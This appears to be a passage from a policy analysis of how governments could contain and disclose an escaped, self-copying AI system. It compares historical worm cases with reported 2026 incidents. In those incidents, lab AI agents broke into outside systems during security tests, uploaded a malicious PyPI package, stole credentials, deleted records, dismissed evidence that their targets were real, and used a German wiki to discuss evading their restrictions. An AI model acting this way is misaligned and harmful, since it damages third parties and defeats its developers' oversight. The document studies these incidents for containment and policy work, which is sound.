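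An internet shutdown would stop the AI's copies from communicating, but it would also stop hospitals, banks and power companies. Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the easiest part to disable, because American organisations run nine of its 12 groups of central servers and organisations in allied countries run the other three. But other computers store its records, so most lookups might continue for about a day. A capable AI system could also avoid the domain name system by using numeric addresses, as Emotet did. Disabling the main routes for internet traffic would need the cooperation of many foreign companies, and physically cutting every connection is probably impossible. Even a successful shutdown would leave the copies in place, and people would have to find them without using the internet.

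Vermeer thinks AI programs used against the rogue system are more likely to work than the other two measures, but calls them highly speculative. One kind would spread to the same computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs. Another would search for and delete copies of the rogue system. These programs might need the same freedom to spread and adapt that made the rogue system dangerous, and the limits that kept them under control could make them too weak to compete with it. They would also enter computers in every country without permission, which would repeat the dispute over the Emotet update on a far larger scale.

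These are extreme measures, and Vermeer leaves out more local ones such as cutting the power to a data centre. Because the extreme measures could fail, a government that waits too long has no dependable way to make up for missing foreign help, though it might still be able to contain a system alone in the first days, while the copies were few and mostly within its borders. Vermeer calls unilateral action at short notice risky and probably insufficient, and argues that planning with other countries beforehand would create better options. A government that detonated nuclear weapons in space or shut down the internet would also have to tell the world why, and keeping the system secret would then have little value.

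## What those responsible for escaped programs have told others, and when

Several people, governments and companies have had to decide what to tell others after their program or hacking tool escaped onto other people's computers. The cases run from a student's worm in 1988 to the AI models that broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026 while taking security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If needing help makes people disclose early, we would expect those who could not contain the program alone to have disclosed soonest.

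### An anonymous warning in 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a yes, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up until machines slowed down or stopped. The worm reached perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

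Morris could not recall the worm. Within hours he contacted Andrew Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who sent an anonymous message to a mailing list for network engineers at about 3:30 a.m. The message passed on an apology and listed three steps that would stop the worm from spreading, but did not name Morris. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 found that the message arrived too late to help because the network was clogged. By then, programmers at Berkeley and elsewhere had analyzed the worm and posted their own fixes.

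The message was effectively a technical notice. Morris needed every administrator with an infected machine to act, and he told them how but hid the worm's origin. That need explains the message well, although remorse might have led him to send the same one. He also had good reason to hide his role. The New York Times named him within three days, and a court later sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

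### Three government cases

Governments have said much less about their escaped programs. In June 2010, VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found the Stuxnet worm on a customer's computers in Iran. Other researchers worked out that it was designed to damage centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. By late September, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Journalists and researchers attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

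The people running the Stuxnet operation apparently knew early on that the worm had spread beyond its target. According to David Sanger's 2012 account in The New York Times, which relied on unnamed officials, President Obama asked whether to shut the operation down. The White House decided to continue, and a newer version later damaged more centrifuges.

Meanwhile, Microsoft patched the flaws that the worm used, and Siemens, whose industrial software it attacked, distributed a removal tool. The US Department of Homeland Security also published advisories, so if the usual attribution is right, one part of the American government was helping people defend themselves against another part's program.

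Stuxnet's makers needed little help containing it, because the worm did almost no harm to computers that were not connected to the equipment it targeted, and they had set it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. Admitting that it was theirs would have ended the operation. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of how a government would behave if it badly wanted a program stopped, but it shows that a government can leave foreign defenders to remove its program without admitting responsibility.

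In early 2017, the US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted help because thieves had stolen some of its hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, then warned the company after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US government later blamed North Korea for the worm.

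The NSA's need for Microsoft's help explains its warning to the company very well. Only Microsoft could repair Windows, and the agency warned it once the flaw had become more dangerous to the agency's own side than useful. The NSA could also do this privately, which limited the embarrassment. The warning gave computer owners 59 days to install the patch before WannaCry appeared. A public statement that thieves had a working tool for exploiting the flaw might have hurried some owners, but probably not many. The tool was public for the last 28 of those days, and hospitals and companies around the world still had not updated their machines.

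NotPetya followed in June 2017. Its makers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread from there into the networks of multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States attributed the attack to the Russian military in February 2018. Russia denies responsibility.

On the first day of the NotPetya outbreak, a security researcher found that a file with a particular name in the Windows folder kept the program from running. Its makers presumably knew this already, and could have saved Maersk and others a great deal of money by publishing it anonymously. But that would also have protected the Ukrainian computers they meant to damage, and most of the losses fell outside Russia. A government that wants its program to keep running doesn't want help stopping it, so NotPetya, like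 Stuxnet, is a poor test of whether needing help leads those responsible to disclose what they know.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face had already shut out OpenAI's agents by the time OpenAI realised they had broken in. The agents were taking a security test and looking for its answers, which they expected to find on Hugging Face's servers. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the systems Hugging Face uses to process datasets and downloaded four private collections of code.

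According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. Like the registries that helped fight Conficker, it acted without knowing who was responsible.

Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to the open model GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models. That access would have been more useful in the first days, but OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved.

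OpenAI had missed several chances to find out. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a scan of its research network, and responders traced the scan to agents taking the same security test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the outage at the internal package store, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. The next day OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the store's software, and on 7 July OpenAI resumed the tests.

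OpenAI's report to JFrog resembles the NSA's warning to Microsoft. JFrog could fix the flaw for all its customers, and OpenAI told it within about a day of investigating. The public did not learn until 15 days later that OpenAI's models had been breaking out of their test environment.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about OpenAI's own network prompted another investigation. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation.

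So a message about stolen credentials had led to the origin of the attack within a day. If a government sends a technical notice but hopes to keep the origin secret, the recipients could still identify it, because they may hold the rest of the evidence.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, saying that defenders needed to understand what had happened and what the models could now do. That reason may be sincere, but the company also had little chance of keeping its role secret, because the victim's records contained the name of its server.

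OpenAI did not need foreign help to stop the agents, because the models were running on its own computers. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that did most of the damage, but it took until 29 July to find and shut down another version from the same family.

OpenAI's first announcement also omitted that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, which the company disclosed on 28 July. Fortune (2026) described strong pressure from security researchers and executives for OpenAI to disclose more. A government that admitted an escape in stages should expect the same pressure, because people who hear it admit responsibility will ask about everything it left out.

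### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company halted all its cybersecurity tests that day. It had found three break-ins by Friday, 24 July, contacted the victims the following Monday, and published its findings on 30 July.

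In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers download most Python software.

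Neither a need for help nor a fear of discovery explains Anthropic's disclosure well. Anthropic needed no help to contain its models, though it wanted to help the victims repair the damage. The two victims it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third. There is also no sign that outsiders were about to trace the break-ins to Claude.

OpenAI's example explains more of Anthropic's decision to disclose. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) also treats OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for Anthropic's review. Once employees knew what the review had found, silence would have risked a leak. Speaking soon after a rival also let Anthropic compare itself favourably with OpenAI. Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed ways in which its own case differed, such as having discovered the break-ins itself.

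In September, Anthropic corrected part of what it had said in July. It had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude had apparently believed that it was in a simulation. It now said that Claude had tended to explain away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish its task. The company regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed, and attributed them partly to its wish to disclose quickly. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

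The first search had also missed a set of records. Anthropic checked these in August and found a fourth break-in, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its test impossible to complete and tried repeatedly to give up, but a fault in the test kept it running. The model then got into a third party's computer and read one person's private information. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

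A government disclosing the escape of an AI system would face the same trade-off between speed and accuracy. The signs that let others recognise the program are fairly easy to check. Explaining why the system acted as it did takes longer, and foreign governments may rely on that explanation to decide whether they are dealing with an accident. If the disclosing government has to withdraw it six weeks later, the others may suspect that it lied the first time. It would do better to say at the start which parts of its account are provisional.

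### Who stopped the package on PyPI

Claude Mythos 5 found fictional instructions telling a company's employees to install a package that did not exist. It created a package with that name and hid code in it, so that the company's computers would install the package and run the code. Because the package repository was real, 15 real systems ran the code. One belonged to a security company that automatically checks new packages. The code sent the security company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into that company's database.

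In the newsletter *Edition 14*, Hakan (2026), who covered the case for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, traced the package through public records. Claude uploaded it on 18 July as mlflow-ui, a name based on the popular package mlflow. PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, but Anthropic says it was available for roughly an hour. The two figures may measure different periods, because Claude published three versions.

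Accounts also differ on who stopped the package. Der Standard credited a man in Vienna, and *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), in the Austrian tabloid Heute, describes him as a security expert who found the malicious program and warned others. Anthropic attributes the removal to PyPI's automatic security systems. Both accounts could be right if the man's warning triggered the quarantine, but Anthropic's July account does not mention an outside report.

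Outsiders had contained the package five days before Anthropic began its review, and to do that they needed to know only that it was malicious. But removing the package did not cancel the credentials it had already stolen, and Anthropic did not contact the victims until 27 July, nine days after the upload.

Anthropic did not name the package in July, but it published how long the package had been available and how many systems had run it, which was enough for outsiders to check a guess. A member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents apparently identified mlflow-ui in early August. Hakan then checked this against public download statistics, which showed 19 downloads through the standard installation program on 18 July, close to the 15 systems Anthropic reported. A government that withheld a laboratory's name but described the escape in similar detail might keep the name secret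 for only a few weeks.

| Incident | Break-in | Company realised | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Claude's package on PyPI | 18 July | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| The other two cases in Anthropic's first account | April or later | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

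Both companies told the public quickly once they knew about the first break-ins, but they were slow to discover them. The delay in an April case would have been disastrous with a system whose copies doubled every five days, because one copy on 30 April would have become nearly 200,000 by 27 July. Such a system would probably attract attention sooner, though perhaps the people whose computers it had captured would notice before anyone at the laboratory did.

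### Meta, Google and a German wiki

Two more companies then made similar admissions. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies, the first known case of its kind involving Google's AI. Within about two months of Hugging Face's announcement, four leading developers had acknowledged break-ins by their models. This timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. One company's admission probably led the others to search their records and reporters to ask questions, and it made each later admission less shocking.

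But outsiders were the first to expose another OpenAI incident. On 4 September, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German website. The agents had used the site to share answers and discuss ways around the restrictions on them. OpenAI confirmed the incident, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). The company said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that did not look like an ordinary security incident, and promised to propose one.

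A standard would help a company that has seen something odd and does not know whether to report it, but it would not have revealed the posts on the wiki. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that developers first need better ways to detect agents communicating with one another, because they can't disclose what they can't see.

### How much need explains

| Case | Whose help they needed | What they disclosed | Does need explain it? |
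|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Everyone running an infected machine | How to stop it, anonymously, within hours | Largely |
| Stuxnet | Hardly anyone's | Nothing | Poor test, because the makers wanted it to run |
| EternalBlue, used in WannaCry | Microsoft's | The flaw, privately, after the theft | Yes |
| NotPetya | Nobody's | Nothing | Poor test, for the same reason as Stuxnet |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | JFrog's and Hugging Face's | Flaws and stolen credentials privately, then its own role publicly | Yes for the private messages, hardly for the public one |
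| Anthropic, July 2026 | Nobody's for containment | Its own role and how the models got out | Hardly |

When those responsible needed help, they told the helpers little beyond what the helpers needed to know. Morris published the steps for stopping the worm without his name. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw. OpenAI told JFrog about a flaw and gave Hugging Face its stolen credentials. This fits the earlier calculation, in which needing help was a strong reason to send a technical notice but a much weaker reason to disclose everything.

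The companies that went further had other reasons. OpenAI could expect Hugging Face to identify it, and Anthropic was following OpenAI. Researchers and customers in their industry also expect companies to publish an account after a serious security failure. A government might feel less of this pressure, because it has no customers to lose to a competitor and can classify the records.

Morris's case is the only one of these in which a program was spreading out of control and the person responsible clearly wanted it stopped. He tried to warn people within hours, which supports the argument, but he was one student with no organisation to consult. A laboratory's lawyers and managers, along with several ministries, might spend days on the wording of the same three steps.

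### What disclosure cost

The companies' openness quickly drew the attention of European regulators. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials said on 31 July, the day after Anthropic's announcement, that the European Commission was in talks with both companies. The Commission's AI Office gained powers in August to enforce the EU's AI Act.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

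The Commission could open formal proceedings in December, though the decision might slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Faisal (2026) in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

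The Commission may not get that far. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. Fighting an investigation would still take up a company's time and money, and might force it to hand over documents it would rather keep private.

OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it had said nothing, because Hugging Face had made the break-in public and held evidence of where it came from. In Anthropic's case, the victims had noticed nothing, and PyPI had already removed the malicious package. If Anthropic had never searched its records, or had kept quiet about what it found, the Commission might have had nothing to investigate. Most of Anthropic's regulatory burden therefore comes from its disclosure, while much of OpenAI's comes from the break-in itself.

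This could discourage other companies from searching, much as the threat of sanctions can discourage countries from looking for outbreaks. But the Commission can hardly ignore a serious incident just because the company reported it, or any careless company could escape the consequences by confessing. It could instead impose smaller fines on companies that report promptly. Other developers will see from its handling of Anthropic's case whether volunteering information made any difference.

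OpenAI also gave up using a research model and accepted slower research while it tightened security, but it would have needed to do much of this to prevent another break-in even if it had kept the incident secret. Disclosure had benefits too. Hugging Face gave OpenAI information it needed for its investigation, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly thanked OpenAI for its cooperation.

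### Escapes that stay secret

These cases exclude escapes that a company or government successfully hid, so they make disclosure look more common than it is. Suppose ten laboratories each have a serious incident. Five disclose it, five hide it, and outsiders uncover one of the hidden incidents. The public then knows of six incidents, five of which (83%) the laboratories disclosed themselves, although the true disclosure rate is 50%.

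Nobody knows what proportion of break-ins stay hidden, but the events of 2026 suggest that hiding one can be easy. The victims in Anthropic's cases had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic itself did not learn of the January case for about seven months. Thousands of messages accumulated on a public German website before independent researchers worked out what was happening. Stuxnet circulated for about a year before VirusBlokAda found it.

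The AI cases also lack the feature most important to the argument, a program that keeps spreading by setting up copies of itself on other people's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore stop their models by ending the tests, and neither had to ask a foreign government to disconnect anything. Their disclosures cannot show what a developer would do if it had lost control and needed help in sixty countries.

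The way companies behave also can't show how states would. A company caught hiding an incident can face fines, lawsuits and questions from regulators. A state is more likely to face diplomatic protests and sanctions, which it may decide to accept. In the three government cases, no government publicly admitted that the program or tool was its own, and only the NSA is reported to have warned anyone.

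Those governments, however, were protecting weapons and intelligence operations. A government that learned of an accidental escape from a commercial laboratory would have less of its own to hide and could blame the company. But it might want to protect the company's lead over foreign rivals. Anthropic published an account a week after its first search. If its government had ordered it to wait, the two victims it had contacted by then might still not know about the break-ins.

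## Arranging foreign help before an emergency

A government may lose days while an AI system spreads if it first has to find out whom to contact in sixty countries and what each country's law allows. It can settle much of this beforehand. Registries and cybercrime police already have standing emergency arrangements, and their experience shows what the newer arrangements for AI still lack.

### ICANN's emergency waiver

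The registries that blocked Conficker's domain names needed ICANN to relax their contracts, and nobody could count on ICANN doing so again. One security expert told Piscitello that people get some leeway the first time they break the rules, but a single mistake the second time would draw far more attention.

ICANN therefore created the Expedited Registry Security Request. Under this procedure, a registry tells ICANN about a serious threat and asks for a waiver, a temporary exemption from a particular clause of its contract. According to internetnews.me (2021), ICANN promises an answer within 15 calendar days. In the meantime, the registry can act, because it may block the names first and request the waiver afterwards.

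Fessenden (2022), an ICANN director, wrote to the registries that they had often used the procedure with police against botnets, some with hundreds of thousands of machines. In August 2021 ICANN opened the procedure to registrars as well and renamed it the Security Response Waiver.

The waiver removes only one obstacle, the contract with ICANN. It would not have helped with the country-code registries that wanted a court order, and it is irrelevant to an AI system that does not use domain names. But governments could copy the idea for cloud companies. If a law protected these companies from lawsuits when they acted in good faith on a foreign government's emergency notice, they could disconnect a suspect machine first and sort out mistakes later.

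### Police contacts at all hours

The Budapest Convention requires each member country to have a contact point that foreign police can reach at any hour. The treaty had 82 members in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The Council of Europe's list of treaty members includes the United States, Japan, Brazil and most of Europe, but not China, Russia, India or South Korea.

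The contact points generally answer quickly. In a test on 7 June 2023, 42 of 68 countries replied within an hour and 61 within a day, while the slowest took more than three days, according to the Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2023). But replying to a test message is much easier than getting a court or an internet provider to act.

The contact points can give technical advice, preserve data, collect evidence and locate suspects, but the treaty gives them no power to disconnect a server. The Council of Europe's *Functioning of the 24/7 Network of contact points* (2025) counts 68 police contact points, 19 in prosecution services and only three in cybersecurity agencies. A notice about a spreading AI system would therefore usually reach a police officer, who would have to pass it to the national cyber response team.

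A second protocol to the convention would speed up some requests. Police could ask a foreign registrar directly who had registered a domain name. In an emergency, the contact points could obtain stored data without the letters of request that the Avalanche investigators had to draft. But the protocol is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* lists four, the latest from Costa Rica in April 2026, along with 52 signatures.

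Even the new procedures would be far too slow outside emergencies. When one government asks another to make a company identify a customer, the protocol allows 45 days to deliver the order and 20 more for the company to answer. If the number of copies doubled every five days, it would grow about 8,000-fold in those 65 days.

### Crime treaties without a criminal

These treaties exist to help criminal investigations, and an AI system's escape may not involve a crime. The hacking offences in the Budapest Convention require a person to act intentionally. Nobody can prosecute the AI system, and an engineer who left an internet connection open by mistake did not intend a break-in.

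This may not matter in the first days. A hospital that finds a strange program on its servers will report a hacker, and police can investigate unknown suspects and ask for foreign help. The difficulty begins when the originating state explains that the escape was an accident. If that leaves no offence to investigate, police may lose their legal basis for using the treaty, and some of the help could become harder to get.

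Police might instead investigate the laboratory for recklessness, if their country makes that a crime. The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of offences other than hacking. But this would give the originating state more reason not to ask for help. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) requires an emergency request for stored data to name the offence under investigation and its penalties, and the obvious suspects would be the staff of the state's own laboratory.

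The protocol also defines an emergency as "a significant and imminent risk to the life or safety of any natural person". A system copying itself between rented servers might not meet that definition until it reached a hospital or a power station, and by then there could be thousands of copies.

Governments could fix much of this with a short agreement that lets the existing contact points handle serious AI incidents even when no one has committed a crime. The agreement would have to cover disconnecting machines as well as handing over data.

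### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

China and Russia have both signed the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which would create its own round-the-clock network. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by early December, but only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Russia's government was due to send the treaty to parliament, with reservations, by the end of 2026.

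The United States has not signed the UN cybercrime treaty. It belongs to the Budapest Convention, but China does not, so neither treaty yet gives the two leading AI powers a common contact network. Even if the UN treaty came into force, it is doubtful that it would apply to an accidental escape, because, like the Budapest Convention, it deals with crime.

Critics worry that the treaty could harm privacy, free expression and fair trials. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that governments failed in January to agree on how much non-governmental groups could participate in meetings about applying the treaty. Excluding these groups could also weaken the response to an AI emergency, because companies, researchers and volunteers did most of the work against Conficker.

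Some governments already want to add a protocol, and in January 2027 the UN will discuss whether to negotiate one. China has proposed making it a crime to deliberately spread false information using AI. Its proposal would also allow some service providers to be held liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI and has a catch-all clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm. Propp sees the January meeting as another opportunity for Russia to try to control information.

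None of these offences seems to fit an accidental escape. Before governments add anything, Britain wants them to show that the convention is insufficient and that no other international framework fills the gap. A provision on help with an escaped AI system might pass that test, but it would need to create a duty to cooperate in containment rather than a new crime.

### Neutral bodies and volunteers

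Some organizations will share information with a nonprofit or a university that they would not share with a foreign government or a competitor. The nonprofit Shadowserver ran the sinkholes for the Avalanche takedown, and Georgia Tech received the Conficker data. In an AI emergency, a neutral body could collect reports of the system from rival cloud companies, remove customer details and tell each country which IP addresses to check.

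The neutral body could also pass on an originating state's technical notice without naming the state. This would make it less risky for the state to ask for help, although recipients might still trace the program back to it. The body would probably need a Chinese partner, because China might not accept a Western organisation as neutral and ran its own sinkhole for Conficker's .cn domain names.

*Zero Botnets* (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021) recommends supporting the people who carry out takedowns and expanding the network of observation points that detect botnet traffic. It suggests that a nonprofit could manage the observation points with users' consent, but acknowledges concerns about privacy and surveillance. It also cites a proposal from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that states should be responsible for harm that botnets within their borders do to others.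 A similar rule for AI would encourage governments to remove copies of a system within their borders, but if it also covered the state where the system originated, it would discourage that state from admitting an escape.

Piscitello expects both formal and voluntary structures to be necessary. Volunteers may not be available at short notice, and under-resourced responses produce more mistakes. But a formal structure cannot make an unwilling registry take part indefinitely, and relying on it entirely may exclude people who cannot join for political, legal or personal reasons. A government could pay a few permanent staff to keep contacts up to date and check lists for errors, while leaving the researchers free to organise themselves.

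### Who has to warn whom about AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying voluntary code of practice sets a five-day limit for first reporting a serious security breach, including a model copying its own weights to an outside system. The Commission could share what it learns from these reports, but the Act does not require it to warn countries outside the EU.

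The White House accord of 29 September 2026 consists of voluntary commitments by American companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. These steps may uncover an escape sooner. The White House has separately demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, so the American government would then learn of the escape, but other governments might not.

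Britain hopes to go further during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight and the disclosure of risks and incidents, among other things. China, Russia and the United States all belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most. Its value for early warning would depend on whether governments have to inform one another or only make companies report to them.

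The most relevant new arrangement is between the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements do not define an incident or require either government to report one. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which might help if one side mistook an escaped system for an attack.

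Researchers at the think tank IAPS had already suggested a more definite arrangement in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a lightweight but formal system through which the United States and China would notify each other and share information. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) would limit the wider AI talks to technical matters and leave out export controls and access to American models. The same limits would suit an incident channel, because they would keep bargaining over chips out of an emergency.

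| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 | Who has to warn whom | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | In force, with at least 82 members | Nobody, but members must help with criminal investigations | Neither belongs |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Three of 40 ratifications | Nobody yet | Both have signed but not ratified |
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must tell the AI Office | Neither belongs, but their companies must comply if they sell in the EU |
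| White House accord | Voluntary | No foreign government is entitled to a warning | Neither takes part |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed | Undecided | Both are in the G20 |
| US–China channel | Agreed in September | No published duty to warn | China only |

Within months of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident if the radioactive release may cross its borders and affect their safety. A companion convention covers requests for help. China, Russia and the United States have joined both, which shows that rivals can accept such rules, though radiation is easier to detect from abroad than a program on a rented server.

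### Help for everyone, or only for those who ask promptly

An AI agreement could promise help to any government that asks, or only to those that give prompt notice. In the earlier decision model, with its starting values, a government stays silent if it thinks it has more than a 69% chance of succeeding alone. If that threshold were higher, more governments would disclose early. The changes to the starting values in the table are invented.

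| Arrangement | Silence is cheaper if the chance of succeeding alone is above |
|---|---|
| No agreement | 69% |
| Help for anyone, which lowers the cost of disclosure by 3 | 73% |
| The same, and late help works 75% of the time instead of 60% | 60% |
| Help only after prompt notice, so late help works 20% of the time | 83% |
| The same, but the government sees only a one-in-four chance that helpers would hold back | 74% |

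Unconditional help makes asking easier because the government does not have to bargain during an emergency. But it also makes waiting safer if late help works much better. In the third row, the delay does not raise the overall chance of failure because the better late help makes up for it. However, the calculation leaves out the damage that copies may do abroad during the delay, so the helpers could still be worse off.

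Governments probably would not believe a promise to help only those that give early notice, since China would remove copies of the AI system from its own power stations however late the American government called. The condition would strongly reward early notice if governments believed it, but if American officials doubt it, the promise encourages early notice little more than an unconditional one would.

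Helpers can more credibly threaten to withhold things they do not need for their own safety. They could always fight the copies on their own territory, but offer a limit on compensation claims only to a state that reported the escape within, say, three days of discovering it. If parliaments wrote the limit into law beforehand, courts would apply it, and angry ministers could not simply withdraw it. Victims might object that this rewards a careless laboratory, so the limit would still have to allow substantial compensation.

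The three days would also have to start when the laboratory had clear warning signs, even if its managers had not yet admitted what the signs meant. Otherwise the laboratory would gain by ignoring the signs. Foreign inspectors would need access to its records to check when the signs appeared.

### A checklist for governments

A government could prepare in this order, starting with the quickest step:

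1. Contacts. List a named person and a deputy at each country's cyber response team, the main cloud companies, the registries and the laboratories at home. Include China and Russia, even if the only route is through their foreign ministries. Call without warning every few months and replace any contact who does not answer within an hour. Agree on a backup channel that does not use email, in case the AI system can read it.
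2. Legal powers. Give one office the power to order domestic companies to disconnect machines, with a court reviewing each order within days. Protect companies that act on an emergency notice in good faith. Let agencies help foreign governments when there is no criminal case, and let them share a laboratory's records abroad. Require laboratories to report a suspected escape within hours.
3. Sample notices. Draft a technical notice and a full disclosure, with blanks for the file's hash, the number of copies, the dates and the emergency contact. Translate both. The Council of Europe already offers bilingual templates for asking another country to preserve data. Mark which statements are provisional, and decide in advance how many days may pass before full disclosure if the number of copies is not falling.
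4. Exercises. Invite countries outside the existing treaties. Papua New Guinea practised with the Budapest network in August 2025, nine months before it joined the convention. Have one team play the originating state and decide what to admit, which RAND's players never had to do. Time how long it takes from the first alert until a company abroad disconnects a server, then fix the slowest step and run the exercise again.
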